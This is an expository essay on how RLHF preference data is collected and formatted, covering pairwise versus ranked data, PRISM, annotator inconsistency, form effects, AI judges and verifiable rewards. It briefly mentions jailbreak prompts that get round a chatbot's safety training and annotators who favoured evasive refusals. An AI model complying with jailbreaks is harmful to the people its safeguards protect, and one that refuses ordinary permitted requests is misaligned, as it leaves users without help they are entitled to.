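When OpenAI turned InstructGPT's rankings into pairs, it had no published evidence that this was better than training on the rankings themselves. Tang and Feng (2025) tested this in *Beyond Pairwise*. They generated several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and had a reward model rank them. They trained Llama-3-8B either on pairs or on records that give the best two answers out of five, in order.

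They also tried two formulas. One is the extension of Bradley–Terry that Ziegler and colleagues had used for choices among four answers. The other, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the answers' positions in the ranking, not their scores, and the chance of picking an answer falls by a fixed factor with each place. With five answers and a factor of one half, the chances are 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%.

| Training | Wins against UltraFeedback's preferred answers | Wins on AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
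|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| DPO on pairs | 62.4% | 41.2% |
| DPO on the top-two ranking, broken into pairs | 52.0% | 33.0% |
| Extended Bradley–Terry on the whole top-two ranking | 64.0% | 40.1% |
| Mallows-RMJ on pairs | 66.3% | 39.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ on the whole top-two ranking | 68.9% | 42.0% |

Breaking up the ranking lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback from 64.0% to 52.0%, with the same information and essentially the same formula. Yet DPO on ordinary pairs reached 62.4%, so collecting pairs in the first place loses little. Changing the formula while keeping the pairs added 3.9 percentage points, and moving from pairs to rankings with the new formula added another 2.6.

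Most of the advantage disappears in the last column, which shows results on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After correction for length, the best ranking method led DPO by less than a point, and SimPO, another method that uses pairs, did better than either, at 44.2%. DPO beat the ranking method on a second base model, but on a third DPO lost by about six points.

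Training on rankings of five answers also took longer, about 3.5 hours compared with 2.3 hours for pairs. The extra time for annotators would matter more, but no person ranked anything in this experiment. Tang and Feng found little benefit from ranking more than the top two answers, and they suspect that people would find it hard to rank the lower answers consistently. TRL has no layout for rankings, which partly explains why datasets use pairs instead, but the case that pairs displaced something much better is weak.

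### Records of who is choosing

PRISM comes closest to recording everything the pair format leaves out. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first filled in a survey in which they described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot and rated how much various qualities mattered to them. They then held conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't try to match their earlier scores. Afterwards, participants rated the reasons for their choice and wrote an average of 29 words about what had been good, bad or missing.

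*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* gives three reasons for using sliders. They encourage people to be subjective, they record how strong a preference is, and anyone can turn ratings into a ranking later but not the reverse. The paper also acknowledges that sliders demand more thought and make answers harder to compare between people. To rank the 21 models, it converts the ratings to pairwise wins and counts close scores as ties. The ranking therefore uses comparisons too, although the dataset stores the fuller ratings.

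All this was fairly cheap. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to about £15,750 in total, or 58p for each set of answers rated. That excludes Prolific's fees, the custom software and the researchers' time, and the models' answers were limited to about 50 words. Still, the cost of annotators' time can't be the main reason so few datasets record who made each judgment.

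The participant profiles show how model rankings differed by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is noise, since the rankings changed considerably even between random samples of 100 people. But even the most popular model in the American sample would be a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three others chosen at random. No single model pleased most people, though a ranking made without participant IDs would still have put one first.

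*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset, Meta's Community Alignment. It holds 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. Annotators chose one answer out of four and explained 44% of their choices. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which neither HH-RLHF nor PRISM offers. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, so the data cost much more to collect than PRISM's.

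Zhang and colleagues also found that the answers people choose between can be too similar to show how their preferences differ, a problem that adding columns to the dataset cannot fix. For example, one grieving person might want a chatbot to offer religious comfort, while another would rather hear that healing takes time. If the model writes four secular answers, neither person's choice reveals this difference. The team surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and found that their values varied widely on two standard scales, one running from traditional to secular and the other from security to self-expression. In English, the 21 models they tested almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers, which matched the values of only 41% of the people surveyed.

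The team then tried to train models towards each end of the two scales using PRISM's prompts. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models did little better than chance. When the answers instead came from a single model told to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", the success rate rose to between about 70% and 90%. The improvement also appeared with DPO, which used ordinary pairs throughout, so the answers on offer can limit what a model learns more than the format does. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would be happier with the trained models.

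### When a narrow majority looks like consensus

A file could record how many people preferred each answer, even without naming them. Suppose 20 people judge two answers to each of two questions. They split 12 to 8 on whether to give a child a phone and 19 to 1 on whether to give a baby honey.

| | Phone | Honey |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring answer A | 60% | 95% |
| Row after a majority vote | A chosen, B rejected | A chosen, B rejected |
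| Score gap that fits the votes | 0.41 | 2.94 |
| Calibration error of one model that always picks A | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Calibration error of five models that split 3 to 2 on phones and agree on honey | 0 | 0.0025 |

The majority rule erases the difference between the questions. Training on only the two identical rows keeps widening both gaps, because nothing in the file would make it stop at 0.41. The pair format could have preserved the split if the team had stored all 20 votes as separate rows, so the problem comes from taking a majority.

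The errors in the last two rows come from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the single reward model with a small group of them. The share of models that score one answer above another should match the share of people who prefer it, and the error is the squared difference between the two shares. Developers can then use each model to train a separate version of the chatbot. A user could pick one version or see answers from several.

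Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets with several judgments per pair, including HelpSteer2. Groups of two to four models beat the best possible score for a single model that picks a winner with certainty. That score is easy to beat, because an ordinary reward model trained on the vote shares can also predict a 60% chance. The group adds several distinct points of view to train on, which an average would blur.

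Vote shares alone can't show whether the same people hold the majority view on different questions. If 60% prefer A on one question and 60% prefer C on another, the same people may form both majorities, or only a fifth of everyone asked may belong to both. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many populations could produce the same shares. They also acknowledge that comparisons between two answers can't show how many people would rank an answer first in a larger set, which would require asking for rankings or a favourite.

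Some evidence of disagreement remains even when only one annotator judges each pair of answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, their term for anything that affected a judgment but isn't in the data, such as the annotator's income or the question on the screen. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary training on pairs ranks answers by Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats the alternatives.

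Their example is a chatbot for students applying to American colleges. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and value advice about campus visits at 1.1 and advice about grants for poorer students at 1. The other 20% value the visit advice at 1 and the grant advice at 10. The grant advice has a higher average value, 2.8 compared with 1.08, but the visit advice wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. Training on ratings would recover the averages if people used the scale in the same way.

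Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the pairs but change the model so that it predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. This can work because divisive and mediocre answers have different patterns of wins and losses. An answer that half the annotators love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike, while a mediocre answer beats the bad ones and loses to the good ones. When the team trained such a model on HH-RLHF without labeling which records concerned helpfulness and which concerned harm, its predictions showed that the two goals conflicted. Marking down answers with a wide range of predicted scores also made the model much less likely to prefer answers that complied with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

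### What later users kept

Extra fields in a dataset are of little use if everyone who reuses the dataset deletes them. Four recent papers used different parts of the richer datasets.

| Paper | What it took | What it used for preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One PRISM prompt with two answers, as a running example | The winner |
| Zhang and colleagues | PRISM's prompts and answers | GPT-4o's choices |
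| Tang and Feng | UltraFeedback's prompts | A newer reward model's rankings |
| Halpern and colleagues | HelpSteer2's answers and judgments | The share of annotators on each side |

Halpern and colleagues kept the disagreement that Nvidia had filtered out before training. The others replaced or reduced the original judgments, but two of them had good reasons. Zhang and colleagues needed labels for particular values, and Tang and Feng needed rankings of new answers.

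The survey by Liu and colleagues looks more like the result of a settled convention. The person who asked about the South African president had scored every answer on a slider, but the survey presents the example under the heading "Pairwise preference examples in PRISM". It mentions PRISM's ratings and profiles only much later, and its accompanying demonstration is built on TRL. A statistician who learned the subject from this survey would first see a dataset of ratings presented as pairs, though one tutorial can't show that the practice is common.

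Of the three possible obstacles, poor performance does little to explain the limited use of ratings and rankings, which did about as well as pairs or slightly better. Expense better explains the limited use of careful ratings and of repeated judgments of the same answers. Lack of support affects rankings and ratings. Participant IDs, however, take little space to store, and TRL lets users add a column for them, so their absence from most files suggests that few teams planned to use them.

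### Reasons, corrections and norms

Written explanations are the one alternative that clearly did worse than simple choices in a matched test. Wang and colleagues trained a model to read two answers and write a verdict. It scored 90.0 on RewardBench when it learned only which answer had won, and 88.1 when it learned from the annotators' full explanations. They suspect that the model learns to reason about why an answer won better on its own than from the explanations. They add that the test covered only about 6,600 tasks, and that more structured explanations might do better than the free-form ones the annotators wrote.

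A researcher might learn from an explanation whether annotators cared about accuracy or tone, even if the explanation doesn't help a model pick the winner. RewardBench measures only whether the model picks the winner. For cases where a person makes the final decision, Wang and colleagues recommend models that write explanations, which the person can read and challenge. Such a model may have to write hundreds of tokens for every comparison, while an ordinary reward model produces a score in about the time it takes to write one token.

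Corrections fit into existing tools more easily. If an annotator fixes an error in an answer, the original can go under "rejected" and the corrected version under "chosen". Such a pair should also be clearer than most, because the two answers differ only where the annotator changed something. But rewriting an answer usually takes annotators longer than choosing between two.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the target itself, whatever the format. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that people can't always rank one value against another. They propose aligning an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those norms. A pupil might prefer a chatbot that writes the whole essay, for example, but a good tutor wouldn't do it. Records for this purpose would need to say which standard an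 answer met or broke, and who had agreed to the standard. (Rubrics, which list what a good answer must do, are the nearest thing in common use.)

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* offers some support for the objection. It notes that people may want things that are bad for them or for others, such as chatbots that act human despite evidence of harm. Halpern and colleagues also accept that a chatbot shouldn't always mirror public opinion. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions, which in effect puts a norm about the chatbot's role ahead of the vote.

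A defender of preference data can reply that negotiating norms won't remove the disagreement. PRISM's participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving each quality an average importance of between 86 and 89 out of 100. When they were asked whether it should reflect their own values, the average answer was 54, and answers were spread widely across the scale. The qualities they called important in the survey only weakly predicted their later ratings. Choices may be a poor guide to what people value, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would expect, or people's general principles may be a poor guide to what they want in a particular conversation.

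In practice, somebody still has to judge whether each answer meets the norm, and InstructGPT's annotators already applied written guidelines when they ranked answers. A team could store a judgment about the tutor's duty in the pair format today by putting the answer that helps the pupil think under "chosen" and the finished essay under "rejected", though the row wouldn't record the duty itself.

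## Experiments on whether the form changes the answer, 2022 to 2026

Adding a button or column to the form helps only if the annotator had a view before seeing the question. An annotator who thinks two answers are equally bad already has a view, but can't record it if the form has no option for it. Someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot should take sides about a celebrity may instead form a view on the spot, from whatever the screen brings to mind. A more detailed form would record that view more fully, but the annotator might have formed a different view if the form had been different.

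Experimenters can look for this second effect by changing the form and seeing whether the answers change, but they first need to know how much answers change when the form stays the same. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had marked "slightly better" were inconsistent, so the team tested its models only on choices marked "much better". The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that answers change a good deal even when the form doesn't.

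### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results greatly.

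Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF. They place annotators' responses on a spectrum by how much each reveals about the person's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, and constructed preferences, which people form while answering, reveal something. Genuine preferences reveal the most. They last over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, fit the person's other attitudes and predict what the person does. Ghafouri and colleagues use the term "measurement artifacts" for responses that go wrong because the form is faulty or the annotator misreads it.

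Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had judged, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found inconsistency in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

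The PluriHarms figure is probably too high. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful annotator should have scored them differently. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

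Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the inconsistent PRISM cases by type. In 44 of them, one person had given different scores to identical answers to the same prompt.

| Type | Cases | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A stock greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
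| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The table classifies inconsistencies but doesn't show how common they are, because it includes only cases that had already failed the 15-point test. Ghafouri and colleagues report that all the inconsistencies about generic content were non-attitudes, but this follows from their definition, under which a non-attitude arises when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference.

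The greeting's scores may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM's participants scored up to four answers together, so they might reasonably give a stock greeting 100 beside three garbled replies and 10 beside three charming ones. The choice of cake slice in Sen's example similarly depended on the other slices on offer.

Inconsistent judgments can still be useful. Thurstone's method relied on people's impressions varying from one occasion to the next. Someone who picks answer A on 75% of occasions can fairly be described as having a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they object to treating answers the same way when a person has no preference at all or when the answer follows the wording or the order on the screen. A standard noise model would learn from all three cases in the same way.

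### Removing noise or removing people

The filtering test mentioned earlier, in which removing inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm, used PluriHarms. Removing the same number of people at random would also overturn some close votes, so inconsistency need not account for all of this. But the removal also had a direction. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. (The abstract presents this as the amount by which filtering moves the mean. If the two halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.)

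The filter probably removes noise. Annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to single out a political or social group. Careless clicking would also produce this pattern, because random marks average about 50, which is too low for a prompt about sabotaging a reactor.

But the filter could also remove people with lenient views, because the scale stops at 100. Suppose two annotators are equally unsteady, and each mark lands anywhere within 20 points of what the person really thinks. The lenient one thinks a prompt deserves 60, so the marks range from 40 to 80, and two of them differ by at least 15 points 39% of the time. The other thinks it deserves 100. Half of that person's marks would land above 100 but are recorded as 100, so two marks differ by at least 15 points only 14% of the time. The lenient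 annotator therefore looks nearly three times as inconsistent.

This could explain some of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between annotators' inconsistency and their average harm rating. An annotator who gives every alarming prompt 100 without reading to the end will also pass the consistency test easily. To separate noise from leniency, researchers could compare annotators with similar average ratings, or repeat some questions and discard only the answers that changed.

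The filter compares people with their own earlier answers, so an unusual view can be kept if the person holds it steadily. This is an advantage over routine quality control, which usually compares annotators with the researchers or with each other. Coyne says a team must decide whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses. Unexpected responses, unlike unstable ones, don't suggest that the person had no view to record.

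Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that their results just reflect inattention by pointing out that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They don't test whether filtering improves a reward model, and they agree that it is an open question whether ordinary RLHF data contains enough inconsistency to matter.

### Scoring and choosing can disagree

Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people may choose one option over another yet rate the other higher. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same effect in judgments of chatbot answers. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. They then converted the scores into choices, so an answer scored 5 counted as preferred to one scored 4.

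The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of 500 pairs, compared with about 33% expected from two unrelated sets of judgments with the same proportions of ties and wins. In most mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and a seven-point scale makes ties likely. The methods produced opposite winners for 14.2% of the pairs. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

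Different people may have done the scoring and the choosing, so some of the disagreement is probably ordinary disagreement between people. In one case, though, the annotators' explanations show how the task could affect their judgments. Those comparing two answers favoured the denser one because the other was dull, while those scoring the answers one at a time marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. Readers notice a dull answer more easily beside a lively one, and they are more likely to check an answer against the request when they see it alone.

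The form also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks with a reference model's answers, the picks based on choices won 45.1% of the time and those based on scores won 39.2%, against 33.9% with no reward model. When people scored the answers instead, the two reward models did about equally well, with gains of 4.3 and 5 points. With 553 test prompts, the six-point gap is barely large enough to take seriously. If it is real, tests made of pairs, such as Arena and RewardBench, may slightly favour models trained on pairs.

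### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Asking annotators to explain an ambiguous choice may not reveal what they preferred. In an experiment in Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, fifty people compared pairs of short replies from HH-RLHF and then explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, the page secretly presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these 200 trials, the person's explanation didn't mention that anything was wrong.

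One participant preferred a reply that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The explanation page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that reply as specific and accurate.

The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about choices. An annotator can invent a fluent, confident reason to suit the text on the screen, so a dataset that stores reasons needs some check on them, such as leaving both answers visible while people write. The experiment doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants couldn't see the two replies together again, and someone who suspected a website error may not have mentioned it. Some people described the reply they had really chosen, so they remembered it but didn't notice or report the swap. Real annotation software also doesn't swap answers.

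Wu also tested whether accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, would reveal unreliable labels. Reversing a random 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered a small reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which few teams would notice. Reversing 16% halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. Labels that a form had produced could therefore weaken training without much effect on accuracy.

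### Two ways to judge a path

All these studies look for faults in how people answer. Another group of researchers has tried to change people's answers to fit the training algorithm's assumptions.

In their work on robots and games, Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people prefer the clip with the greater *partial return*, the total reward collected during the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people prefer the clip with lower *regret*, which measures how much worse the behavior is than the best available from the same starting point. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision, so the regret is high too.

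*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose it starts five squares from the goal, so its best possible score from there is 50 − 5 = 45. One path goes three squares directly away from the goal and ends on a coin. The other goes three squares towards the goal and collects nothing.

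| | Away, with a coin | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Distance left | 8 squares | 2 squares |
| Best possible from there | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

Both models convert the difference into a choice probability using the same curve as Bradley–Terry. Partial return predicts that people choose the coin 73% of the time, while regret predicts that they choose the path towards the goal more than 99% of the time. If people chose based on regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return would infer from their choices that driving towards the goal is good in itself, or that coins are bad.

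In a game of this kind, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and that training based on regret produced vehicles that drove better. They also proved that partial return can leave the true rewards undetermined even with unlimited data. If every clip has three moves, adding 2 points to each move adds 6 to both clips and changes no comparison. But it can turn a loss of one point per move into a gain of one, so that the vehicle scores more by driving around forever than by arriving. This resembles the missing zero point in the pair format.

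### Teaching people to fit the model

After Knox and colleagues changed the algorithm to suit people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of changing people's answers to suit the algorithm. First, they displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. Second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to choose. Third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

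| What they changed | People in each group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to use it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | Yes | No clear effect |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Too small to be sure |

Showing the number on the screen worked well but cannot be done in practice, because it requires knowing the rewards the algorithm is supposed to learn. Teaching people worked without that knowledge. But in a new game with spaceships, people who had learned to calculate regret chose much as the control group did. Those who had learned regret also reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired. The control group already tended to choose by regret, which left less room for a shift.

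Rewording had the least predictable effect. In a version with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, the decision-making question had no reliable effect. A third question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both the rewards collected and where the vehicle ended up. It didn't reliably do that, and it unintentionally moved choices towards regret.

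Most of the changes helped the algorithm learn better rewards. The clearest exception was teaching people partial return, which led the algorithm to learn worse rewards than it did from the control group's choices. People had followed the model correctly, but choices based on partial return can provide too little information to determine the true rewards. Getting people to follow a preference model therefore doesn't help if the model is a poor one to learn from.

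These experiments were small, and the researchers removed anyone who misunderstood the game or preferred a path with the worst possible ending. They removed 33 of 60 people from the rewording experiment and 19 of 49 from the teaching experiment. In the teaching experiment, they removed 9 of the 19 people in the control group but only 1 of the 11 in the group that learned about regret. The statistical tests also compare hundreds of individual choices, but each person made about 50 of them, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

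Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present all this as an improvement. They say they change only how people turn their goals into a choice, not the goals themselves. This is similar to telling survey respondents that "income" means income before tax. They add that a team could deliberately ask both kinds of question, since an algorithm learns from partial return that winning the lottery is good and from regret that buying a ticket is unwise.

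That defence is convincing for the game, because the researchers had told everyone what each square was worth and could check what the algorithm learned against those values. When people compare two replies to someone who is grieving, there are no known values to check against, so nobody could tell whether training the annotators had helped them express their view or had given them a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the conflict between partial return and regret also mostly disappears for chatbots, because chatbot training usually treats a whole answer as a single step.

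### Knowing that the answer trains a machine

People may also change their answers without any teaching. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game.

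According to WashU's own account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, participants whose choices trained an AI held out for a fair share more often, even at a cost to themselves. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. The change persisted after the researchers told people that their choices no longer trained anything.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people change their behavior to instill habits they want in the AI. In the university's account, Kool is more cautious, noting that the team didn't ask people about their motives and that the instructions may have brought out an existing dislike of unfair offers. Either way, a developer who wanted to know how people usually split money would have gotten the wrong answer.

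Chatbot annotators generally know that they are training or testing a system, so their choices may show how they think a chatbot should behave, while a user's thumbs-up shows what pleased that user. The annotators' choices might be more useful for alignment.

### Survey, rulebook or self-fulfilling model

Whether instructions should change annotators' answers depends on what RLHF is for. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe it as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. A survey is meant to find out what a defined group of people think, so if an annotator changed an answer after reading the guidelines, a survey researcher would worry that the guidelines had biased the answer. Moderators apply somebody's rules about what to allow, so the head of a moderation team would take the same change as a sign that the training had worked.

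After reading OpenAI's public reports and documentation from 2017 onwards, D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current practice falls short of survey standards. They find weaknesses in four areas: whether the questions measure what they are meant to, which population the annotators represent, how developers combine the answers, and how developers interpret the result. They also find that the rules are hard to scrutinize because they are so deep in the system. A company can therefore defend a choice as its own policy when annotators had little say in it, or as human preference when someone objects to the policy.

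The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a stronger way a method can shape what it describes. In the 1970s, traders on the Chicago options exchange began using the Black–Scholes formula, which calculates what an option should cost. Prices at first fitted the formula poorly, but as traders used it to find underpriced and overpriced options, their trades moved prices closer to it. MacKenzie calls this performativity, in which using a model helps make its assumptions true. He also describes counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world fit it less well.

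Applying the idea of performativity to preference data is an inference, since none of these experiments was designed to test it. Performativity requires that people's use of the model moves their answers towards what the model assumes, so a changed answer alone is not enough to show it.

Ghafouri and colleagues' results don't meet this standard. A reactor prompt that scores 100 in one wording and 0 in another shows an ordinary wording effect, which makes the data fit the assumption of stable preferences less well. Filtering out people who answer inconsistently would improve the fit, but only by changing whose answers are included.

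Treiman and colleagues' results look more like counterperformativity. Developers assume that people behave the same way when training an AI as they would otherwise, but telling people about the training makes this less true.

The lessons in partial return and regret come closest to what MacKenzie described among traders. People learned the algorithm's assumption and then chose as it predicted. But researchers set out to produce this effect, and no one measured whether it lasted beyond one session. MacKenzie's traders were not in an experiment and adopted the formula because it made them money. The rewording results can be explained without such a theory, because "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path do you prefer?" are different questions, and sensible people may answer them differently.

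Something more like MacKenzie's case may occur in ordinary annotation work. Stiennon and colleagues trained annotators to share the researchers' taste, which made the Bradley–Terry model's assumption of a single set of scores more accurate for their own data. Showing performativity would require following the same annotators over time and checking whether they still applied that taste when the job no longer rewarded it.

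Survey methodologists have a design that could at least measure the effect of the form. *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, by Eckman, Kern and colleagues, describes an experiment in which about 900 people labelled the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language. It used five versions of the annotation task, with three labels per tweet in each version, to see whether the versions led to different labels and different models. A laboratory could do the same with preference pairs by randomly assigning annotators to a forced choice, a choice that includes "both bad", or separate scores. It would also need to repeat some questions in the same form, to measure how often people change their answers even when the form doesn't change. No laboratory has published such an experiment from its own commercial annotation work.

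## Rubrics, automatic checks and AI judges, 2022 to 2026

If lock-in keeps the pair format in use, researchers should have found it hard to abandon even when something better came along. Since 2022, AI models have taken over much of the choosing between responses, and two newer training signals, rubrics and automatic checks, don't require comparisons.

### A model does the choosing

In an experiment reported in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic asked a language model, instead of people, which of two replies was less harmful. The prompt contained the conversation, a principle, the two replies labelled (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". For each pair, a program picked one of sixteen principles at random. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The model labelled 182,831 pairs for harmlessness, and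 people supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. Everything after the labelling was the same as in ordinary RLHF, so Anthropic only had to replace the judge.

The labels did gain something. The team kept the probability the model gave to each letter, not just the winner. If the model gave (A) a probability of 70%, training aimed for a score gap of 0.85, at which the Bradley–Terry formula also predicts 70%. A plain win would have kept pushing the gap wider. The fractional labels worked much better than plain ones. Anthropic had discarded the same kind of information from people's eight-point marks earlier that year. (When the model reasoned step by step first, it became almost certain every time, so the team capped its confidence at 60%.)

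Crowd workers found the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm. But part of the gap may come from a change in instructions. The workers in this test were told to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones, while those who produced the older labels only had to pick the less harmful reply and often picked a refusal.

AI judges also decide which finished model is better, and their prompts have changed little. The instruction to "act as an impartial judge" appears in a prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) and in the ArenaHard prompt that *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints. The ArenaHard judge first writes its own answer to the question, then compares the two answers it was given, and must finish with one label from a fixed list, which includes "Tie, relatively the same".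 A prompt in *JudgeBench* (2024) allows only "A", "SAME" or "B", where "SAME" means that both answer the question equally well. It has no verdict for two bad answers, although Chatbot Arena's visitors chose that option in 17% of their votes.

Researchers apply the term "human preference" loosely to such verdicts, though *Constitutional AI* distinguished "human feedback" from "model feedback". In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) say they aim to move models toward human preferences. In their experiments, GPT-4o turned preference pairs into checklists, a Qwen model applied the checklists, and GPT-4.1 decided which trained model had won. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI judges match human preferences on about 3,000 medical prompts. Their "preferred" answer was one that a practitioner had approved,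 and they deliberately altered it to make the other, without anyone comparing the two. "Predicted human preference" would be a more accurate term for most of these verdicts, but only where someone has checked the predictions against people's judgments.

### Programs that check the answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks each answer 1 or 0 by comparing it with a known solution or, for code, by running tests. The usual training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If a model writes 16 answers to a problem and 4 are right, GRPO subtracts the average mark, 0.25, from each mark and divides by the standard deviation. Right answers then get +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO still compares answers with each other, but it uses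 a new mark for each answer instead of stored comparisons.

Verifiable rewards spread quickly. GRPO dates from 2024, and by July 2026 Liu and colleagues were calling these rewards a central approach to training reasoning models in maths and coding.

The change also appears in the software. Hugging Face lists TRL's GRPO trainer, which takes only prompts, among its regular trainers. The trainer for PPO, the older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is now in the experimental section. Hugging Face also provides code that converts a preference file into a prompt-only one by deleting both answers. A team that moves to GRPO can therefore reuse its old prompts without the preference judgments it collected for them.

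This is better evidence of a decline in the use of PPO than in the use of pairs, since the scores GRPO needs may still come from a reward model trained on pairs. Automatic checks can also produce more pairs. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes developers putting a correct solution under "chosen" and an incorrect one under "rejected".

### Marking against a list

Most requests have no answer that a program can check. A rubric is a list of things a good answer should do, and a judge, usually an AI model, marks which of them an answer does. Gunjal and colleagues turn the marks into a reward with

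r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each c is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if not, and each w is the item's weight. A verifiable reward is the special case of one item, "the answer is correct".

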